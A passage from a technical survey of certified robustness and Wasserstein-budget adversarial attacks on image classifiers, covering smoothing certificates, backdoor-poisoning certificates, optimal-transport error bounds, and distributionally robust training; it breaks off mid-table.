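Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, add noise to a network's weights as well as its inputs and take a majority vote over the results. Their theorem bounds the error under attack on new data drawn from the same source as the training set. With high probability, this error is at most the training error, counting narrow wins for the correct class as errors, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. The bound holds for input changes up to a radius that depends on the votes and on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. Smaller norms improve both the error bound and the radius, so they add a training penalty that reduces the norms.

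Jin and colleagues calculate the radius in their experiments with the KL certificate, $\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2)}$. They choose the largest noise that reduces generalization by about 2% on MNIST and about 5% on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report that the penalty preserved high accuracy on all four datasets and modestly increased the certified radius. It added 0.5% to 3.3% to the training time in the three settings they timed. Their radii are probably smaller than necessary, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows a random base classifier and so applies to the same votes. For a 90-to-10 vote with $\sigma = 0.5$, it would certify 0.64 instead of 0.51.

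In federated learning, many clients train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. Some clients may plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen label whenever an input contains a certain pattern. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares the distributions of noisy model weights with and without the backdoor. In each round, the server shrinks the weight vector to length $\rho$ if it is longer, then adds Gaussian noise. After training, it takes a vote over noisy copies of the final model.

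This noise reduces the effect of a one-round attack over the clean rounds that follow. Two weight vectors of length at most $\rho$ are at most $2\rho$ apart, so after noise is added, the total variation distance between them is at most $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1$. By a general property of f-divergences, each later clean round then multiplies the divergence between the two models by at most this number. With $\rho=\sigma$ the factor is 0.68, and ten clean rounds leave about 2% of the original divergence. For their guarantee, Xie and colleagues assume that each malicious client attacks once, all in the same round.

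### Certificates for poisoned training data

An attacker who alters training examples poses a harder problem, because a small change in the data passes through the entire training process. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) treats training and prediction together as one function of the dataset and the test input. Its threat model separately limits the number of altered training examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The attacker may replace examples but not add or delete them.

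The defence draws a random bag of $k$ training examples, adds noise to their features and possibly their labels, and trains a model. It repeats this thousands of times and takes a vote among the models. Here the divergence compares the distribution of noisy bags from the clean dataset with the distribution from the poisoned dataset. Each distribution is a mixture with one component for every possible bag, and there are so many bags that calculating its density directly is impractical.

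Rose and Oprea pair each clean bag with the poisoned bag that contains the same positions in the dataset. Mixing cannot increase an f-divergence, so the divergence between the mixtures is at most the average divergence over the pairs. For Gaussian noise, a pair's divergence depends only on how many poisoned examples are in the bag. Suppose the attacker alters $m$ of $n$ examples, each by a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$, and the bags are drawn with replacement. For total variation, the bound is

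$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sum_{s=0}^{k}\binom ks\Big(\frac mn\Big)^s\Big(1-\frac mn\Big)^{k-s}\Big[2\Phi\Big(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt s}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big].$$

With bags of 50, a poisoning rate of 1%, $\epsilon=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, about 60% of the bags contain no poisoned example. Without feature noise, the defender has to assume that the attack succeeds on every other bag, which gives a total variation of 0.395. Feature noise lowers it to 0.285, so the lead that the winning class needs drops from 79 to 57 percentage points. Using hockey-stick divergences instead of total variation can reduce the required lead further. In settings that earlier papers had solved exactly, the method gives the same certificates.

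The tests used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. On a version of MNIST that contains only the digits 1 and 7, against a backdoor with a feature budget of 1, the method kept over 45% certified accuracy with 2% of the training set poisoned. An earlier defence, RAB, which adds noise to the full training set without drawing bags, had only trivial certified accuracy when more than 0.5% was poisoned. The improvement over RAB is large, but 45% is low for a task with two digits, because a classifier that always answers "1" is immune to every attack and correct on about half of the test images.

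The advantage of limiting the attacker's feature changes also disappears quickly as the limit rises. On the full MNIST dataset, the certificate was much better with a feature budget of 1 than with no limit, but a budget of 2 gave nearly the same result as no limit. Label noise helped only on the datasets with two classes, because the label is the only training signal and randomizing it does more damage than blurring a few pixels.

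### The least error that any classifier can have

A certificate gives a lower limit on the robustness of one classifier. The robustness of all classifiers also has an upper limit, which depends only on how the classes are distributed. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog (2020), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, calculate this upper limit for two classes. The divergence here is between the distributions of the two classes.

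Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the two classes, each equally common, and let the attacker move any input by at most $\epsilon$. Pair examples from $P$ with examples from $Q$ in any way that respects both distributions. If two paired examples are no more than $2\epsilon$ apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint. The classifier has to give one answer there, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. The attacker's best pairing minimizes the share of pairs that are farther apart than this:

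$$D_\epsilon(P,Q)=\min_\pi\ \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim\pi}\big(\|X-Y\|>2\epsilon\big).$$

This is an optimal-transport problem in which moving mass costs nothing up to a distance of $2\epsilon$ and 1 beyond it. The least possible error under attack is

$$\tfrac12\big(1-D_\epsilon(P,Q)\big).$$

The pairing argument proves that no classifier can beat this limit, and a duality theorem for optimal transport shows that some classifier reaches it. At $\epsilon=0$, the transport cost is the total variation distance, and the formula gives the same error as the best detector in the previous section.

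Suppose the classes are $N(1,1)$ and $N(-1,1)$. Without an attack, the best rule classifies by sign and has an error of $\Phi(-1)=15.9\%$. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker shifts each class half a unit toward the other, which raises the rule's error to $\Phi(-0.5)=30.9\%$. No other rule does better. The shifted classes $N(0.5,1)$ and $N(-0.5,1)$ have a total variation of 0.383, so we can pair their samples so that 61.7% of the pairs coincide. Before the shifts, the points in those pairs are one unit, or $2\epsilon$, apart. The attacker can therefore move both points to the same place, where any rule misclassifies at least one of them, so the error is at least half of 61.7%, or 30.9%. With a budget of 1, the attacker can make the classes identical, and no classifier does better than guessing.

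The rule that is best without an attack can also perform poorly under one. Suppose the classes are $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,4)$. The best clean rule chooses the narrow class when $|x|<1.36$, with an error of 33.9%. An attack with a budget of 0.5 raises this error to 51.9%, which is worse than random guessing. Moving the threshold to 2.35 reduces the error under attack to 45.5%, because the rule then classifies more of the narrow class correctly, although it misclassifies most of the wide class.

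When data have many coordinates, a small L-infinity budget can greatly raise the lowest possible error. Suppose each of 784 independent Gaussian coordinates has unit variance and a mean of $+0.1$ in one class and $-0.1$ in the other. Without an attack, the lowest possible error is $\Phi(-2.8)=0.3\%$. It rises to 8.1% if an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.05, and to 50% if the attacker can change each by 0.1, which is a tenth of a coordinate's standard deviation.

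Both papers also calculate limits for image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. These calculations need a distribution for each class, but the true distributions are unknown. If each class consists only of the images in the dataset, images from different classes are usually far apart, and an ideal classifier makes no errors on them until the budget reaches half the distance between the closest pair from opposite classes. The minimum error on new images could be higher, since the full classes may contain closer pairs.

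## Experiments on images with a Wasserstein budget

The flow-based certificate in the previous section could guarantee a prediction only while the attacker moved a percent or two of an image's brightness by one pixel. To learn how trained networks behave at that budget and beyond, researchers attack them. They count brightness as mass, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and search for

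$$\max_z\ \ell(z,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad W(x,z)\le\epsilon\sum_i x_i .$$

Here $W$ is the smallest total distance over all transport plans from $x$ to $z$, where each unit of brightness contributes the Euclidean distance from its old pixel to its new one. In colour images, brightness moves only within its own channel (red, green or blue).

### Why the projection is hard

For an L-infinity budget, the projection step of PGD only clips each pixel. For a Wasserstein budget, even checking whether an image is allowed means solving an optimization problem. If the step has produced an image $w$, its projection solves

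$$\min_{z,\Pi}\ \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\delta,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the distance from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ and $\delta$ is the total transport cost allowed. The plan $\Pi$ has an entry for every pair of pixels. That makes about 615,000 unknowns for an MNIST digit and 7.5 billion for an ImageNet photograph, and an attack may need hundreds of projections per image.

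Wong and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by letting brightness move only within a 5 by 5 pixel window around its starting point. Each pixel has 25 possible destinations, so there are 19,600 unknowns for MNIST and 3.8 million for ImageNet. For $n$ pixel values and a window of width $k$, the work per iteration drops from order $n^2$ to order $nk^2$. The attack stays within the original budget, because restricting the transport plans can't make the computed distance smaller than the true one. The restriction could make the attack weaker, but a 7 by 7 window gave similar results on MNIST. A 3 by 3 window was clearly too small, at least against a model trained to resist L-infinity attacks, which kept 41% accuracy at a budget of 1.83.

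### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues also made the projection approximate. They added the term $\gamma\sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}$ to the objective, which rewards plans that spread brightness evenly over many destinations. This is called entropy regularization. The solution then has a simple form:

$$\Pi_{ij}=\exp(\alpha_i+\beta_j-\psi C_{ij}-1),\qquad z_j=w_j-\gamma\beta_j .$$

The algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, adjusts the three sets of unknowns in turn. It sets the $\alpha_i$ so that each row of the plan adds up to the brightness of the original pixel, and the $\beta_j$ so that each column adds up to $z_j$. It then raises $\psi$ if the plan's transport cost is above the budget and lowers it if the cost is below. The name comes from the Sinkhorn iteration, an older method that rescales the rows and columns of a table until they have the required sums. On CIFAR-10, 30 to 40 rounds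 were usually enough, and each round took about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images.

With this attack, Wong and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3% at a budget of 0.1. A budget of 0.01 was enough to fool it on a quarter of the images. On MNIST, the attack succeeded half the time at 0.5 and 94% of the time at 1. Rounding every pixel to black or white, a common defence for handwritten digits, hardly helped.

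A smaller CIFAR-10 network with certified robustness to L-infinity changes of 2/255 did much better, with accuracy falling only from 66% to 61% at a Wasserstein budget of 0.1. Robustness to L-infinity changes may therefore carry over to Wasserstein changes, but the 61% figure comes from the same attack, which later work showed to be weak.

### Dimming and clipping

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found a flaw in Wong and colleagues' definition of the budget, which measured the distance between images after normalizing their pixel values to add up to one. Normalization removes any difference in overall brightness, so a photograph and a much darker copy are at distance zero. Hu and colleagues divided every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30 and tested the darkened images on the model Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein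 attacks. The model misclassified 86% of them.

The search algorithm of Wong and colleagues had always restored the original total brightness, so the training data had included no dimmed images. Hu and colleagues added the missing condition to the definition, requiring an attacked image to have the same total brightness as the original and every pixel to lie between 0 and 1.

The limit on pixel values caused another problem. A transport plan can move more brightness to a pixel than the pixel can hold, and earlier implementations clipped the excess. Suppose the attacker moves 0.3 units to a neighbouring pixel that has room for only 0.1. Clipping removes the other 0.2 units, and normalizing the image again raises every pixel's share slightly, as if those 0.2 units had been scattered over the whole image. If they land ten pixels away on average, the transport cost rises from 0.3 to about 2.

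Clipping rarely pushed the original attack over budget, because the attack often used less than half of its budget. But when Hu and colleagues built stronger attacks that used the full budget, clipping put the images over it by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%.

Their constrained Sinkhorn algorithm makes clipping unnecessary. It adds a multiplier for each pixel, which stays at zero while the pixel is within range and otherwise holds the pixel at the maximum. This constraint raised the time to attack the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes. Starting each projection from the solution of the previous one reduced that to 38 minutes.

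Most of the attack's added strength came from changing the gradient step. Wong and colleagues used only the sign of the gradient, which changes every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that hardly affect the loss. Hu and colleagues changed each pixel in proportion to its gradient and took much larger steps. On an ordinary MNIST model, the average budget needed to fool the model fell from 0.46 to 0.135.

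### Optimizing the transport plan

Wu and colleagues tested the approximate projection directly. They drew two random distributions over 400 points, 0.797 apart, and projected one onto the set of distributions within 0.5 of the other. The exact projection lies at a distance of 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn returned distributions at distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the amount of regularization. When they raised the budget to 1, the original distribution was already within it, so the projection should have left it unchanged. Projected Sinkhorn still moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555.

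The six-pixel strip from the first section, with brightness $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$, helps to explain the error. Entropy regularization makes every pixel send some brightness to all its neighbours. Suppose each pixel sends 5% of its brightness to each adjacent pixel. Most of these flows cancel out, and the result is $(1,1,0.95,0.05,0,0)$. The plan moves 0.25 units of brightness, although moving 0.05 units would produce the same image. The algorithm counts all 0.25 units against the attacker's budget, so most of the budget is used on flows that cancel out.

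The error also interferes with PGD. If the gradient step is small, the projection pulls the image back toward the original by more than the step moved it, and the attack makes almost no progress. This is probably one reason the larger steps used by Hu and colleagues worked so well.

Wu and colleagues avoid the approximation by searching over transport plans instead of images:

$$\max_{\Pi\ge0}\ \ell\Big(\sum_i\Pi_{i\cdot},\,y\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\delta .$$

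Each pixel of the attacked image is a column sum of the transport plan, so the loss gradient for an entry of the plan is the gradient at its destination pixel. For a given Lagrange multiplier on the Wasserstein constraint, the projection can treat each row separately. It subtracts from each entry the multiplier times the transport distance, then lowers all entries in the row by the same amount, but never below zero, until they add up to the source pixel's original brightness.

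For example, suppose a pixel has brightness 0.6, and a gradient step has changed its row from $(0.6,0)$ to $(0.7,0.5)$, where the second entry is the brightness sent to the next pixel. With no penalty on transport, subtracting 0.3 from each entry restores the sum to 0.6 and gives $(0.4,0.2)$, so 0.2 units move. A penalty of 0.2 first lowers the second entry to 0.3. Subtracting 0.2 from each entry then gives $(0.5,0.1)$, so only 0.1 units move. With a penalty of 0.4, nothing moves. The bisection described in the first section finds the penalty at which all the rows together just meet the budget, which usually took 15 rounds.

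Their other attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method. In each round, it makes a linear approximation of the loss, finds the best plan within the budget for that approximation, and mixes that plan with the current one. A mixture of two plans within the budget is also within the budget, so the method needs no projection.

Computing the best transport plan for a linear loss can be numerically unstable. Suppose all the brightness is on one of two pixels, and the budget allows half of it to move to the other. At the correct Lagrange multiplier for the budget, moving and staying are equally good for every unit of brightness, so the multiplier alone does not determine how much should move. A tiny rounding error can then move all of it, using twice the budget. Wu and colleagues break such ties with a little entropy regularization, far too little to blur the image.

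Their attack also pushed some pixels past full brightness, with values as high as 4.1 on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. They therefore finish with an exact but slower projection that also limits how much each pixel can receive. This repair weakens the attack, raising the model's accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 from 42.6% to 63.4%.

Even with the repair, the attack was far stronger than projected Sinkhorn. In the CIFAR-10 comparison in the first section, where accuracy was 3.4% under the new attack and 65.6% under projected Sinkhorn at a budget of 0.005, Wu and colleagues gave the older attack two advantages. They reduced its regularization to make it stronger, and they let it ignore the limit on pixel values. With the regularization that Wong and colleagues used, it left accuracy at 85.7%. Wu and colleagues also ran the first Wasserstein attacks on ImageNet, though on only 100 images. At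 a budget of 0.005, their attack reduced a network's accuracy on these images from 72% to 7%, while the retuned older attack reduced it to 38.1%.

### The dispute over image-shaped perturbations

Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations traced the contents of the picture, while L-infinity perturbations also covered the background. They took this as a sign that the Wasserstein distance captures the structure of images. Wu and colleagues disagreed. They used the same distance but solved the problem almost exactly, and their perturbations changed only a few pixels. When they increased the regularization in their Frank-Wolfe attack, the perturbations traced the outlines of the picture's contents, as Wong and colleagues' had.

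The strip example shows how this happens. Heavy regularization spreads each pixel's brightness to its neighbours. In a flat region the flows cancel, but at an edge more brightness flows from the bright side to the dark side than comes back. The perturbation is therefore a slight blur, visible mainly along edges. An experiment in the appendix of Wong and colleagues supports this explanation. With much stronger regularization, their attacked digits became so blurred that the attack could no longer fool the model.

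The evidence favours Wu and colleagues on the outlines, but the budget still ties the perturbation to the image more loosely. The black background of an MNIST digit has no brightness to move, so with a 5 by 5 window, any change must lie within two rows and two columns of a stroke, no matter how exactly the algorithm solves the problem.

### Comparing budgets across papers

Wong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both measure the budget as the share of brightness moved times the distance in pixels. The exact attack therefore broke the CIFAR-10 network at a twentieth of the budget that the original attack needed, 0.005 instead of 0.1.

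Hu and colleagues measure colour images differently, normalizing the red, green and blue channels separately and adding up the three distances. Moving 10% of the brightness in every channel by one pixel therefore counts as 0.3 instead of 0.1. They also multiply each budget by the number of pixels before reporting it, so 100 on MNIST means $100/784=0.128$. For CIFAR-10, it is unclear whether they multiply by 1,024 pixels or 3,072 colour values, so 100 could mean 0.098 or 0.033.

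The MNIST results are comparable across papers because the images have a single channel. At a budget of 0.128, the attack of Hu and colleagues left the Wasserstein-trained MNIST model from Wong and colleagues with 39% accuracy. Wu and colleagues reduced the same model's accuracy to 1.1% at a smaller budget of 0.1, so exact projection probably matters more than the improved gradient step.

The choice of distance between pixels also affects the budget. The flow-based certificate used the number of steps along rows and columns, so a diagonal move has length 2 instead of 1.41.

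A small Wasserstein budget can also permit large changes to individual pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If they average 0.5, a budget of 0.005 allows an attacker to move 7.7 units of brightness by one pixel. The attacker could darken 15 values by 0.5 and brighten their neighbours by the same amount. This change has a Euclidean length of 2.7, whereas the CIFAR-10 guarantee in the previous section covered a length of 0.5. This makes it less surprising that an ordinary network fails at a budget of 0.005.

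### Adversarial training and the limits of a failed attack

Wong and colleagues also used their attack for adversarial training. They varied the budget during each attack, hoping to avoid a model that holds up at the budget used in training but fails just beyond it. On CIFAR-10, each attack started at a budget of 0.01, which they raised by half every five steps until the model made an error or 50 steps had passed. The resulting network had 80.7% accuracy on clean images and 76% under attack at a budget of 0.1, compared with 3% for the ordinary network under the same attack budget.

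Wu and colleagues instead trained networks with their Frank-Wolfe attack, then attacked both these networks and the ones Wong and colleagues had released. The table gives the networks' accuracy after the attacks. The projected Sinkhorn column uses the stronger, retuned version.

| Network | Budget | Projected Sinkhorn | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.1 | 95.2% | 63.4% |
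| MNIST, trained by Wong and colleagues | 0.1 | 93.8% | 1.1% |
| MNIST, trained by Wu and colleagues | 0.1 | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Wong and colleagues | 0.005 | 81.0% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Wu and colleagues | 0.005 | 80.1% | 56.8% |

The three MNIST networks have similar accuracy under projected Sinkhorn but very different accuracy under the exact attack. The network trained by Wong and colleagues is even more vulnerable than the one with no defence. Wu and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to the attack used in its training. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues' training helped, but much less than it had seemed to. The lowest accuracy Wu and colleagues found for that network was 41.2%, with Frank-Wolfe, compared with 56.8% for their own.

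Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can use every attack available at 0.005, so the released CIFAR-10 network can have at most 41.2% robust accuracy at 0.1, not the 76% first reported. Wu and colleagues' 56.8% is also an upper bound, and a better attack could lower it.

True robustness can't improve as the budget grows, so a rise in measured accuracy shows that the attack's search has failed. When Wu and colleagues ran Frank-Wolfe against the MNIST network from Wong and colleagues, the network's accuracy rose from 4.8% at a budget of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. They traced the rise to the repair for overbright pixels, since accuracy fell steadily to zero without it. A result from Hu and colleagues calls for similar caution. Their own CIFAR-10 network kept about 43% accuracy as the printed budget rose from 200 to 1,600. The network may have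 withstood the larger budgets, or the attack may have failed to exploit them.

Stronger attacks also make training harder. Wu and colleagues trained their MNIST network at a budget of 0.3 because training collapsed at 0.4 and 0.5. At a test budget of 0.5, their network kept 59.7% accuracy, while Wong and colleagues' network kept 0.6%.

### Shifts, rotations and blurs

Small shifts, rotations and blurs move an image only a short Wasserstein distance, so Hu and colleagues tested whether a network trained against Wasserstein attacks is also more robust to them. The table gives the accuracy of their networks and of ordinary ones.

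| Change to the image | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation by 10° | 97.7% | 88.7% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
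| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 93.1% | 75.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |

Hu and colleagues count only the results on blurred CIFAR-10 images as a success. On MNIST, the Wasserstein-trained network did worse than the ordinary one in almost every test. Its results on rotated CIFAR-10 images were a little better than Hu and colleagues imply. A 10° rotation lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by eight percentage points and the Wasserstein-trained network's by three, but the Wasserstein-trained network was already ten points less accurate on unchanged images.

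Hu and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to adversarial training itself, which does not protect the network at large enough budgets. Shifting an MNIST digit by 5% of the width has a Wasserstein size of about 1, and a 20% shift has a size of about 4. Under attack at a budget of 1.02, the Wasserstein-trained network kept 14% accuracy. It still classified 91.2% of the digits correctly after the 5% shift, because a plain shift is only one of many changes of that size and far from the most damaging. Accuracy under the worst attack is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under a typical natural change of the same size, and vice versa.

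Training with the 5 by 5 window also can't include a shift of more than two pixels. Hu and colleagues also suspect that the budget allows too much. A shift moves all the brightness in the same direction, whereas an attacker can move the brightness of neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. They suggest limiting the variance of the movements in the transport plan. This variance is zero for a pure shift, but the limit isn't a convex condition, so it doesn't fit into the existing projection algorithms.

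### Letting brightness appear and disappear

All these attacks keep the total brightness fixed, although many harmless changes to a photograph do not. Subramanyam, in *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, relaxes this condition with unbalanced transport. The plan no longer has to carry away exactly the brightness of the original or deliver exactly that of the attacked image. Instead, the objective penalizes any mismatch:

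$$\min_{\Pi\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}+\eta\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\mathbf 1\,\|\,x)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi^\top\mathbf 1\,\|\,z).$$

The KL divergence here is $\sum_i a_i\log(a_i/b_i)-a_i+b_i$, the form for positive quantities that need not sum to one. It compares the brightness that the transport plan moves with the brightness in the image.

The attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0% and that of an MNIST network to 1.7%. It reduced the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' Wasserstein-trained CIFAR-10 network to 0.67%. Subramanyam notes that his distance is not comparable with those in the earlier papers, so these figures do not show that his search is better.

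His settings also make it doubtful that the damage comes mainly from transport. With $\tau=0.01$, and leaving aside the small entropy term, moving a unit of brightness to the next pixel adds 1 to the objective, while removing it from one pixel and creating it in the next adds at most 0.02. Dimming a whole image by a factor of 30, the change that exposed the flaw in the original definition, would add only 0.007 per unit of brightness. His check on the budget covers only the brightness that moves. The attack takes ten gradient steps of size 0.02, which could change a pixel by up to 0.2, or 51 grey levels, and the projection would do little to limit this.

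Training on these attacks did not make networks more accurate under natural changes either. After a shift of 20%, Subramanyam's MNIST network classified 42.8% of the digits correctly, compared with 47.9% for the ordinary network.

### Work since 2025

Some recent papers on images use the Wasserstein distance for purposes other than limiting the change to a single image. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) targets scores that estimate how strongly a model has memorized a training example, and one of its attacks maximizes the distance from the original image instead of limiting it. The attack sets one pixel at a time by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 255 and keeping the half that gives the larger distance. Other recent "Wasserstein attacks" apply the budget to the data distribution, as in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, or share it among the images in a training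 batch, as in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025).

Transport would also be a natural way to measure changes to a point cloud, the set of points in space that a laser scanner produces, but *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024) lists the L2 norm, the Chamfer distance and the Hausdorff distance as the common constraints. The Chamfer distance averages the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, and the Hausdorff distance takes the largest such distance. Like the Wasserstein distance, the Chamfer distance does not depend on the order in which the points are listed. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) keeps the L-infinity size of the change below $\epsilon$ and adds the Chamfer distance to the loss as a penalty, on the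 grounds that the L-infinity limit alone does not make the change imperceptible.

The Chamfer distance can miss changes that the Wasserstein distance detects, because many points may share the same nearest neighbour. Suppose nine points lie at 0 and one at 10, and an attack moves eight of the nine to 10. Every point in each cloud still coincides with a point in the other, so the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are both zero. The Wasserstein distance is 8, since four fifths of the mass has moved ten units. *NoPain* (2025) uses optimal transport for point clouds, but to construct the attack rather than to limit the perturbation.

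For time series, *GENADA* (2026) describes the usual budget as an Lp ball around the original signal. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) applies an L-infinity limit at each time step to signals from beam-loss monitors in a particle accelerator. In one recording, a perturbation within this limit changed the classifier's answer throughout the attacked stretch and left the rest of the signal unchanged. An L-infinity limit counts a slightly delayed spike as a large change, as it does an image shifted by one pixel. Under a Wasserstein budget the delay would count as a small change, but the budget would require non-negative signals and a rule for changes in their total.

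## Experiments that shift a whole data distribution

The attacks in the previous section gave every image its own budget. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the attacker instead divides a single budget among all $N$ examples of the observed dataset $P_N$. The designer picks the model parameters $\theta$ that do best against the worst distribution $Q$ within that budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P_N)\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta].$$

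The attacker can move examples if $D$ is a Wasserstein distance, but can only change how much each example counts if $D$ is a KL divergence.

### The dual problem and the price of movement

The inner maximum ranges over all distributions in the ball, which no computer can search directly. Duality turns it into a separate small problem for each example. If labels cannot change, the worst-case loss for the order-$p$ Wasserstein distance equals

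$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_z\big[\ell(z,y_i)-\lambda\|z-x_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

To derive this, we subtract $\lambda$ times the transport cost from the loss and add $\lambda\delta^p$, for some $\lambda \ge 0$. This never lowers the total for an attacker who stays within the transport limit, so the maximum without the limit is at least the worst-case loss. Removing the limit also lets the attacker treat each example separately, because the examples no longer share a constraint. The two quantities are equal at the $\lambda$ that minimizes this upper bound, provided that the attacker may split an example's weight between different places.

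Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed in 2018 to use the penalty version of the attack, with $\lambda$ fixed in advance, and train on the resulting examples. The penalty is usually $\lambda$ times the squared distance an example moves. If the loss rises at a constant rate $g$ near an example, the attacker gains $gt-\lambda t^2$ by moving it a distance $t$, which is largest at $t=g/(2\lambda)$.

Fixing the penalty $\lambda$ on movement has two drawbacks. First, *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) notes that convergence guarantees for this kind of training typically need a large $\lambda$. If the loss also curves upwards with second derivative $L$, the best movement becomes $g/(2\lambda-L)$, which grows without bound as $\lambda$ falls towards $L/2$. Second, a fixed $\lambda$ corresponds to some radius, but not necessarily the intended one,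 as *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* points out. The radius can also change during training. If the network's gradients all halve, the attacker moves every example half as far, so the attack weakens as the network improves.

At $p=\infty$ the budget applies to each example separately, so DRO becomes ordinary adversarial training with the same radius for every point. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) credits this observation to Staib and Jegelka (2017). For finite $p$ the budget applies to an average, which cannot exceed the maximum. An attacker with a shared budget can therefore use any attack that respects the per-example limit, and can often do better.

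### The small-budget formula

When the radius is small, the loss is nearly linear around each example. Moving example $i$ by $t_i$ in its worst direction then raises its loss by about $g_it_i$. Here $g_i$ is the size of the gradient in the dual norm, which is the Euclidean length for Euclidean movement and the sum of absolute values for L-infinity movement. The attacker maximizes the average of $g_it_i$ while keeping the average of $t_i^p$ at or below $\delta^p$. Hölder's inequality gives the maximum, so the worst-case loss $V(\delta)$ satisfies

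$$V(\delta)=V(0)+\delta\,\Upsilon+o(\delta),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1N\sum_i g_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The attacker reaches it with $t_i=\delta\,(g_i/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$. Bai and colleagues take the formula from earlier work on the sensitivity of DRO problems and prove it for $p>1$ when the loss changes at a bounded rate.

Suppose two examples have gradients 3 and 1, and the radius is 0.1. If both move by 0.1, the average loss rises by $0.1\times(3+1)/2=0.200$. With $p=2$, $\Upsilon$ is the root-mean-square gradient, $\sqrt5\approx2.236$. The attacker moves the first example by 0.134 and the second by 0.045, which raises the average loss by 0.224. With $p=1$ and linear losses, the attacker would move only the steeper example, by 0.2, which would raise the average loss by 0.300.

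Robust training at a small order-2 radius is therefore close to ordinary training with an added penalty of $\delta$ times the root-mean-square gradient.

### Attacks on published robust networks

Earlier papers used Wasserstein balls to motivate training methods but tested the resulting networks with ordinary per-image attacks. Bai and colleagues turned the small-budget formula into an attack whose budget is shared across the test set. Each step moves every image in its worst direction, by an amount that depends on its gradient, and a projection then brings the whole test set back within the Wasserstein ball. With $p=\infty$ and an L-infinity distance between images, the attack is PGD.

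A shared budget helps most when images lie at different distances from the decision boundary. If ten images lie at distances of 1, 2, and so on up to 10 grey levels, an attacker with a per-image limit of 2 can fool two of them. An order-2 budget of 2 allows squared movements totalling 40, which is enough to fool the four nearest images because they need only $1+4+9+16=30$. The attacker uses less of the budget on images that are easy to fool and moves others farther than the per-image limit allows.

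The attacker must also avoid using up the allowed perturbation on images that the network already gets wrong. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps rising after an image is misclassified, and its gradients there can be large. Bai and colleagues modified an existing loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, DLR is the negative of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Their rectified version, ReDLR, is zero for every misclassified image, so the attack leaves those images alone.

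The experiments tested top networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong per-image attacks.

| Attack | L-infinity radius 8/255 | L2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
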